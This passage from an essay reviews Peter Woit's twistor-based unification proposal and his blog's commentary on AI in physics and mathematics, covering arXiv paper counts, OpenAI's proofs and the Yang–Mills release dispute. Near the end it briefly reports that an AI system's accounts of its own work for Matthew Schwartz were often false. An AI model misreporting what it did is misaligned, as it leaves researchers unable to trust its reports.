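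Others confirm the difficulty. *A fermion primer* (2026) says that one can write down a Euclidean action for Weyl spinors, but not a Hermitian one, which physicists would normally want. *Something Anomalies can tell about SM and Gravity* (2024) says more bluntly that starting a calculation from Euclidean Weyl spinors changes the nature of the problem. *A Spin(4) gauge theory of space, time, gravitation, matter and dark matter* (2025) may offer a less drastic way out. It gives a consistent term for the motion of a right-handed spinor alone, by treating the unwanted left-handed part as the conjugate of the right-handed one. If that works in a full theory, the difficulty is a weaker argument for Woit's proposal. Lucy Zheng, one of the paper's authors, told Woit about it in the comments under *Twistors and Wick Rotation* in March 2026. He replied that he had not seen it and would take a look.

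### Twistors and the other forces

The Standard Model needs more than the weak SU(2). It needs a circle group, U(1), which combines with the weak SU(2) to give electromagnetism, and the SU(3) of the strong force. The T of the previous argument also changes under the right-handed SU(2), which a Higgs field should not do.

Woit deals with these problems using twistors, which Roger Penrose introduced in 1967. Twistor space has four complex dimensions, and each point of spacetime corresponds to a two-dimensional plane in it. That plane is also the space of right-handed spinors at the point, so spinors are already part of the geometry. Woit then picks a complex line inside the plane. Multiplying vectors on the line by a phase gives a U(1), and rotating the remaining three complex dimensions gives an SU(3).

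The particles' hypercharges, which determine how they respond to the U(1), then follow by addition. The line contributes −1 and each of the other three dimensions contributes 1/3. Left-handed spinors contribute 0, and the two components of a right-handed spinor contribute −1 and +1.

| | Left-handed pair (0) | Right-handed (−1) | Right-handed (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line (−1) | neutrino and electron: −1 | electron: −2 | neutrino: 0 |
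| Other three dimensions (1/3) | up and down quarks: 1/3 | down quark: −2/3 | up quark: 4/3 |

With three colours for each quark, this makes sixteen states, all with the correct hypercharges. Jogesh Pati and Abdus Salam had already arranged the particles in much the same way in 1974, by treating electrons and neutrinos as a fourth colour of quark. Woit's contribution is a geometrical origin for the pattern, so the match with the known particles cannot by itself show that the geometry is right.

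Gravity uses the right-handed SU(2). Physicists have known since the 1980s that one can write Einstein's equations using only that half of the rotations, and loop quantum gravity began from equations written this way. Woit concedes that this does not solve the known problems of quantizing gravity.

In *Spacetime is Right-handed* (2023), Woit set most of this aside and concentrated on the spinors. He builds vectors from right-handed spinors alone, in both ordinary spacetime and Euclidean space. After Wick rotation, a vector splits into one part that rotations leave fixed and three that rotate, so the time direction comes from the geometry. Both kinds of spinor in ordinary spacetime become right-handed spinors in Euclidean space, which addresses a worry about left-handed electrons. They rotate like any other particle with spin, and could not do so if ordinary rotations had no effect on left-handed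 spinors. Woit also credits earlier proposals by Fabrizio Nesti, Roberto Percacci and others that pair gravity with the weak force, though these did not use Euclidean space or twistors.

### What is missing

Woit acknowledges gaps in his proposal. The 2021 paper does not explain the three generations of particles, and without that explanation there is little hope of explaining the particles' masses. Its U(1) and SU(3) fields are defined on twistor space instead of spacetime, and he had not constructed a full theory there. The 2023 paper leaves open how to recover the usual theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces. In a March 2026 blog post, *Twistors and Unification*, he wrote of the same problem, "I don't at this point know how to do this".

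He has also changed his starting point. In 2021 he took Euclidean space as fundamental and derived ordinary spacetime from it. By March 2026 he found it more useful to start from the twistor description of ordinary spacetime and to treat Wick rotation as something like a choice of gauge. A month later, in *Wick Rotating Spinors and Twistors*, he said he was "still confused" about how best to make his version of Wick rotation work.

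His most recent write-up is *Notes on Wick Rotation and Chiral Field Theories*, a preliminary version dated July 2026. He begins with a simpler case with one dimension of space, where a right-moving wave depends only on x − t. The usual Wick rotation needs left-moving waves as well. Woit instead starts with a right-moving theory on a sphere and chooses an equator to represent ordinary spacetime. In four dimensions, twistor space replaces the sphere. The notes make the idea clearer but do not contain the missing theory. In *New Morning*, a blog post from early November, he reported new ideas about chiral particles that he hoped to write up by the end of the year. He also welcomed a new paper by Witten on how to define gauge theories with such particles on a lattice. Witten's interest suggests that Woit has at least chosen an important problem.

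The proposal has attracted much less interest. *Is Spacetime Really Doomed?*, a related essay, received an honorable mention from the Gravity Research Foundation in 2022. In Science 2.0's *Twistors a new direction for a unified theory*, the particle physicist Tommaso Dorigo called the hope that twistors might reveal something about matter particles "a speculation", and declined to debate whether physics should rest on beautiful mathematics. Woit told FirstPrinciples in 2025 that the people he most wanted to reach had probably read the 2023 paper as a vague idea, imprecisely expressed. He was trying to write something longer and more precise. A year later he wrote that "just about no one else seems interested in any of it".

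### Is it testable?

Woit's proposal does not yet meet the standard he applies to string theory. Pauli's joke about the blank rectangle, which Woit used against M-theory, fits his own work fairly well at this stage. In 2021 he hoped that a finished theory would make predictions that differ from the Standard Model's. He also suggested that a gravity that treats left and right differently "may have observable implications", but he did not work out what they would be.

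His idea does leave less room for adjustment when it disagrees with the facts. It adds no extra dimensions or landscape of possible universes, and it has to reproduce a particular theory that experimenters have tested in detail. If nobody can derive the weak force from the left-handed SU(2), the main claim fails, whereas a string theorist whose six-dimensional shape gives the wrong particles can try another shape. Still, Woit has already changed his starting point once, and even many failed attempts to finish the idea may not rule it out.

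Woit came close to answering the charge in *Twistors and Unification*, where he quoted Paul Dirac's view that a search for beautiful equations, joined with sound insight, leads to progress. With no hints from experiment, Woit wrote, "it could be our only hope". String theorists have long defended their subject in a similar way. Woit replies that their theory is ugly, but that is a matter of taste, and many of them would disagree.

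A better defence is that he asks little of other people. He objected to string theory partly because it took up most of the jobs and public attention in its field without making a testable prediction, whereas he works alone and explains his idea mainly in technical papers and posts. But in the July 2026 notes he called it "a much more promising starting point for unification than anything else" tried so far, which is hard to justify before the theory exists.

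## How the blog came to write about AI

In November 2018, four years before ChatGPT, Woit wrote about AI and string theory in a post titled *The End of (one type of) Physics*. He was responding to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that an AI might work out the consequences of a version of string theory that was too hard for any human. Rees thought that if its results matched the measured constants of nature, people would probably accept the result. Woit replied that string theory had "no known equations to solve", so the difficulty of the calculations was not the problem. He expected physicists to set the machines to work anyway, "performing ever more complex, elaborate and meaningless calculations, for ever and ever".

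Woit did not rule out that a machine could do better. When a reader suggested that a superhuman AI might find a final theory no human could understand, he answered that it should also be smart enough to write a textbook. But he saw little for a machine to learn from, because the Standard Model already fits nearly all the data. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder agreed about unification but thought machine learning could help with dark matter, where astronomers do have data. John Horgan wrote that Stephen Hawking's 1980 suggestion that computers might take over theoretical physics was a joke at the time and is "still a joke".

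In December 2025, Steve Hsu, a physicist and AI entrepreneur, announced that the journal *Physics Letters B* had published a paper whose main idea came from GPT-5, a language model made by OpenAI. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim found that the idea was wrong. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Woit quoted Oppenheim's joke that a year earlier AI could not count the letters in "strawberry", and now it was "contributing incorrect ideas to published physics papers". Oppenheim expected AI to help the best researchers but also to produce many worthless papers that look sophisticated enough to pass peer review. Woit thought this was too optimistic because, in his view, the field had no way to recognise bad work even before AI.

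Hossenfelder replied in the comments that "nonsense", Woit's word for the paper, was somewhat harsh. She wrote that GPT had gone from useless to mostly correct at physics in a year, though it still lacked originality. She also welcomed the coming flood of papers, because once anyone could generate a new theory of dark matter in a ready-to-submit format, journals might finally refuse to publish such papers, which she thought they should have done twenty years ago. Woit did not see why journals that had never separated the worthless from the worthwhile would start now, and feared the flood would "finish off the field for good".

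The little evidence so far supports Woit. In February 2026 he pointed to a paper in *Nuclear Physics B* that looked AI-generated and had reached arXiv only after the journal published it. A commenter explained that arXiv reconsiders a rejected paper if a reputable journal accepts it, so people with weak papers have a reason to try journals first. Another physicist reported that a large publisher had begun using AI to write referee reports. But these are anecdotes, and Woit relied on an AI detector, which can also flag papers whose authors used AI only to correct their English.

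### Counting the papers

*Various and Sundry*, a post from mid-2025, relayed one reader's estimate that one or two nonsensical papers a day were appearing in a section of arXiv close to hep-th, which covers theoretical high-energy physics. In February 2026 Woit used arXiv's search page to count submissions to hep-th and compared them with the same dates in earlier years. *Looks Like it is Happening…* reported that they had nearly doubled.

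A commenter, Jerry Ling, noticed that Woit had searched by the date of each paper's most recent version. A December 2024 paper revised in January 2026 was therefore counted in January 2026 instead. Counting this way always makes recent months look crowded, because their papers have not yet had time to be revised and counted in a later month. In *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, Ling's colleague Philip Chang (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeat the searches using original submission dates. Woit then posted corrected figures.

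| Period, compared with a year earlier | By latest version | By original submission |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 780 → 1,192 (+53%) | 815 → 855 (+5%) |
| January 2026 | 659 → 1,137 (+73%) | 544 → 617 (+13%) |
| 1–15 February 2026 | 333 → 581 (+74%) | 276 → 311 (+13%) |

The AI analysis also mistakenly treated the surge in revisions as real, and suggested that authors might be using AI to revise their papers. The physicist Andrew Fowlie (2026) was sceptical and ran a simulation in which authors submitted and revised papers at a constant rate. It produced the same surge in the latest months.

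Woit called the remaining 13% rise a "2-3 sigma signal", meaning two or three times the size of a typical random fluctuation, and expected the year's later numbers to settle the matter, which they did. In his August post *HEP-TH and AI*, he counted papers by the date they were first submitted, using a program ChatGPT wrote for him. Submissions over three summer months were about a third higher than in previous years, and in August they were 49% higher than a year earlier.

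The jump in the number of papers is far too large to be chance, but its cause can't be determined from the count. Hossenfelder had warned in February that arXiv's rules had changed and that the number of scientists keeps growing, especially in China. Woit replied that such growth has its effect over longer periods. He is probably right that AI explains most of the jump, even though few of the papers openly relied on AI-generated results.

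Counting papers doesn't measure their quality. Woit scanned the August submissions and saw no sign that they had become more interesting, "rather the opposite". The physicists who answered his request for examples were more positive about the tools than about the papers. Emil Martinec, a string theorist, found Claude "tremendously useful" for numerical work but said it needed close guidance because it had no physical intuition. He expected AI to produce more derivative papers and hoped it would also help sort through them. Others said AI let them enter subfields they would once have avoided.

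Woit also blamed AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, for a paper that a King's College London press release had promoted as making string theory testable. David Marsh, one of the paper's authors, replied that no agent had written it. The "AI" was a machine-learning method for speeding up a statistical calculation. Woit's objection to the press release still stands, but he had been making the same objection to string theory publicity for twenty years.

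### What the companies want from mathematics

In early June 2026 the blog had no category for AI. By late November it had one with 15 posts, mainly because of mathematics. AI systems had just solved the Erdős unit distance problem, a well-known question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, when a group of mathematicians released the Leiden Declaration on 2 June. The declaration is a statement on the threats AI poses to the culture of their subject. Woit called it excellent in *End of Civilization News*. Two months later, Michael Harris wrote in Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* that it had become "something of a consensus among mathematicians". Harris had just taken part in a panel on the declaration, so he may have met more supporters than opponents.

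Woit asked why companies would spend so much on obscure problems with little practical value. He answered that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on which company's technology looked better. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who works on such problems, gave another reason in the comments. He wrote that most of the effort to improve a model is not specific to mathematics, and that mathematics offers clear, objective benchmarks for measuring progress.

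Both explanations can be true, since an objective benchmark also makes a good advertisement. Kalai's explains why companies test their models on open problems, but Woit's better explains the publicity. Woit's explanation gained some support in October, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Its researchers had used simple prompts to give an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. In *Slopocalypse*, Woit argued that a company wanting only to improve its product would have tried far fewer problems and worked on making the answers readable.

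He thought OpenAI was exploiting a weakness in how mathematicians reward each other. They give credit for solving well-known problems as a proxy for the new understanding they want. The proxy worked while people could rarely solve a hard problem without learning something that others could use, but a machine can supply a correct proof that nobody has understood. Kalai's experience suggests that this doesn't have to happen. He found the solution of the unit distance problem beautiful and thought AI might help simplify mathematics, a job he called important but thankless.

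Woit also complained that some of the 722 papers were wrong and asked whether anyone could trust the rest. About 45% came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that such code is a valuable signal, but that AI-written code should be tested further, which nobody has done systematically for these papers. Three retractions out of 722 is a small number, and Woit's argument about understanding would matter even if every proof were correct.

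He made his most practical suggestion in September, after an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The model proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, a smooth flow pushed by a smooth force can break down after a finite time. Its method came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock". Two others who had been working on the problem with some help from AI disputed OpenAI's handling of credit.

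*A Modest Proposal* argued that anyone who obtains a proof with AI should publish how they did it, as experimenters do, including which models and training data they used, what prompts they gave and when. Experimenters describe their methods partly so that others can repeat the experiment, which matters less for a proof that anyone can check. Woit argued that publishing these details would let other mathematicians adopt the methods, help settle priority disputes by providing a dated record, and let journals treat a result differently if the only human contribution was to type "solve problem X".

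The proposal is good, and a company could follow it with little effort if a short prompt really was enough. It would help less where the model is secret or the computing is too expensive for a university, and outside estimates put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof above $10 million. The mathematicians' group that advises OpenAI also asked companies to give details of how they get their results and to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. The 722 papers came out about a week later.

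Woit has written little about the wider dangers of AI. In October he said he had "a lot of trouble knowing what to think" about the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems act in line with human goals. He was sure only that mathematicians, and everyone else, had an "OpenAI alignment problem", because the company's behaviour was so far from what was good for them. That remark was partly a joke, and was about the company's incentives. He has taken no position on whether people can control AI systems themselves.

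### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October OpenAI announced a result much closer to Woit's own subject. Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed in 1954, is the kind of gauge theory that describes the weak and strong forces. "Pure" Yang–Mills theory leaves out matter particles such as quarks. The hard question is whether the lattice version has a well-defined limit as the grid spacing shrinks to zero and the volume grows to infinity. OpenAI's models had written a proof that this limit exists in four dimensions by 9 September, and had put it into Lean by 16 October.

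Another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems requires a proof that the theory exists and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI said only that it had proved existence, which it called "part of" the prize problem. Woit called even this extremely misleading. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote in the official description of the problem that an existence proof by compactness does not count unless it also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap.

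A simple sequence shows why they excluded it. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, ... is bounded, so some subsequence of it converges, but the limit is 1 or −1 depending on which terms one keeps. Compactness can similarly show that some sequence of finer and finer grids approaches a limit, without showing what the limit is like or whether another sequence would give a different one. Woit wrote that OpenAI had produced "exactly the sort" of proof that the rule excludes.

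OpenAI had given its material to five physicists, including Jaffe, before making any of it public. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, names the institute's David Gross as chairman. Gross shared a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, though 4 gravitons, the blog where the physicist Matt von Hippel published *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), noted that Gross was not known for this kind of mathematics. Gross's group agreed that the mass gap was still open. It also found that the theorem OpenAI had first offered for checking was "a bit too weak" to show that the limit was Yang–Mills theory, so it wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

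So the proof establishes more than the existence of a limit, though passing those tests does not by itself show that it satisfies the Clay rule. Woit is right that the prize problem remains unsolved, but a result can be a great advance without solving it. Jaffe and Witten wrote that even a construction in finite volume "would represent a major breakthrough", and OpenAI's proof covers infinite volume.

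Woit had a stronger case against another phrase in the press release, "a unified completion of the Standard Model". He guessed that this meant a theory based on the symmetry group SU(5). That theory combines the weak, strong and electromagnetic forces, and experiments ruled it out long ago. In November Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI, described the completion as the simplest unified theory containing the Standard Model's gauge fields and matter particles, which fits Woit's guess. OpenAI may have meant "completion" as physicists use it, for a theory that remains well defined at energies where another breaks down. But such a theory should also reproduce the original at low energies, and Craig's description does not mention the Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs.

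Woit also objected to the secrecy. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a statement of 3 November by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), said they were checking whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones and would then release the code. They planned to keep the 1,147-page written proof private for longer, while they worked out how to understand and use it. Under their rules, they should get credit for that understanding but not for the proof. Woit thought this gave five people a private head start. The mathematicians' advisory group called for immediate release, and many prominent theorists signed a statement criticising the practice.

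The Lean code came out on 10 November (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). Within hours, other people were using AI agents to turn it into written explanations. Woit said this made it pointless to withhold the original. On 25 November the group relented and released everything it had, marking the remaining items as unassessed.

Douglas and colleagues still defended a short, fixed delay. They wrote that a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but someone has to check "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They had also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on. But they accepted that a group should not set the policy it applies, and said they would delay no further releases until physicists had discussed the matter openly. Their findings are a good reason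 to check a result before publicising it, but a weaker reason to withhold a written proof while its reviewers use it for research. OpenAI had also already publicised the result.

### Can AI help with the deep problems?

In February Woit was "still resisting learning how to use AI agents", but by August he was using language models to plot data and explain confusing points about twistors. In November he found it encouraging that Witten credited Claude with technical help on the new lattice paper, and liked seeing AI help "a great talent do even better".

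He still doubted that AI could solve the problems he cares about most. In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, from October, he wrote that understanding chiral gauge theories would take a much deeper insight, and that helping with this was "far beyond the capabilities of current AI frontier models".

He was discussing a 123-page paper that Craig had written with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's latest model. The weak force is chiral, and physicists have struggled for fifty years to put it on a lattice. In 1998 Martin Lüscher showed how to do this for forces of the electromagnetic type. Part of the difficulty is that the rule for adding up the matter fields' contributions leaves a phase undetermined, and physicists must choose it without breaking the gauge symmetry. Craig proposed a strategy for extending Lüscher's result to the larger symmetry groups of the Standard Model, and Astra led the proof.

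Craig had apparently never published on lattice gauge theory, and Woit was intrigued that AI had let him work outside his field. But Woit considered the result a modest advance in a programme that physicists had largely abandoned as unpromising. Craig called the result a step towards defining the theory. He has not shown that the construction has reflection positivity, which the lattice version needs to correspond to a quantum theory in which probabilities add up to one.

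Claude's best-known calculation in this field came after von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve one of the big outstanding problems in scattering amplitudes, the quantities that give the probabilities of particle collisions. Physicists calculate these in successive corrections called loops, each much harder than the last. People at Anthropic asked Claude for a six-particle amplitude at nine loops, in a highly symmetric relative of the theory of the strong force, and mostly told it to keep going. It finished for one or two thousand dollars, and the physicist Lance Dixon confirmed the answer. Claude used known methods, so the result is little evidence of whether it could find the kind of insight Woit had in mind, but it does show that an AI can now do specialist work at the limit of what experts had managed.

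In March, the physicist Matthew Schwartz reported on using AI for something closer to ordinary research. According to a reader's summary on Woit's blog, AI went in three months from failing at Schwartz's problem to solving it more than twenty times faster than a good graduate student would. It also needed close guidance, and its accounts of what it had done were often false.

Woit had argued that using AI to push forward "a complicated proposal that was stalled for good reason" was unlikely to lead anywhere interesting. The best evidence against this is the Yang–Mills proof, which he had not heard of when he made that judgement. The proof drew on ideas that Tadeusz Bałaban had developed in the 1980s, in a programme so long and technical that few people followed it, and AI carried that programme to a result physicists had wanted for decades. A programme can stall because its idea is wrong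 or because the work is too much for people, and AI can help a great deal with the second problem.

The chiral problem may turn out to be of either kind. Craig says OpenAI's unified theory includes the Standard Model's matter particles, which are chiral, and that its models proved the theory exists by starting from a lattice and taking the limit. If Gross's group confirms that the theorem means this, AI will have made real progress on the problem Woit thought was out of reach, though possibly without providing the geometrical explanation he is looking for.
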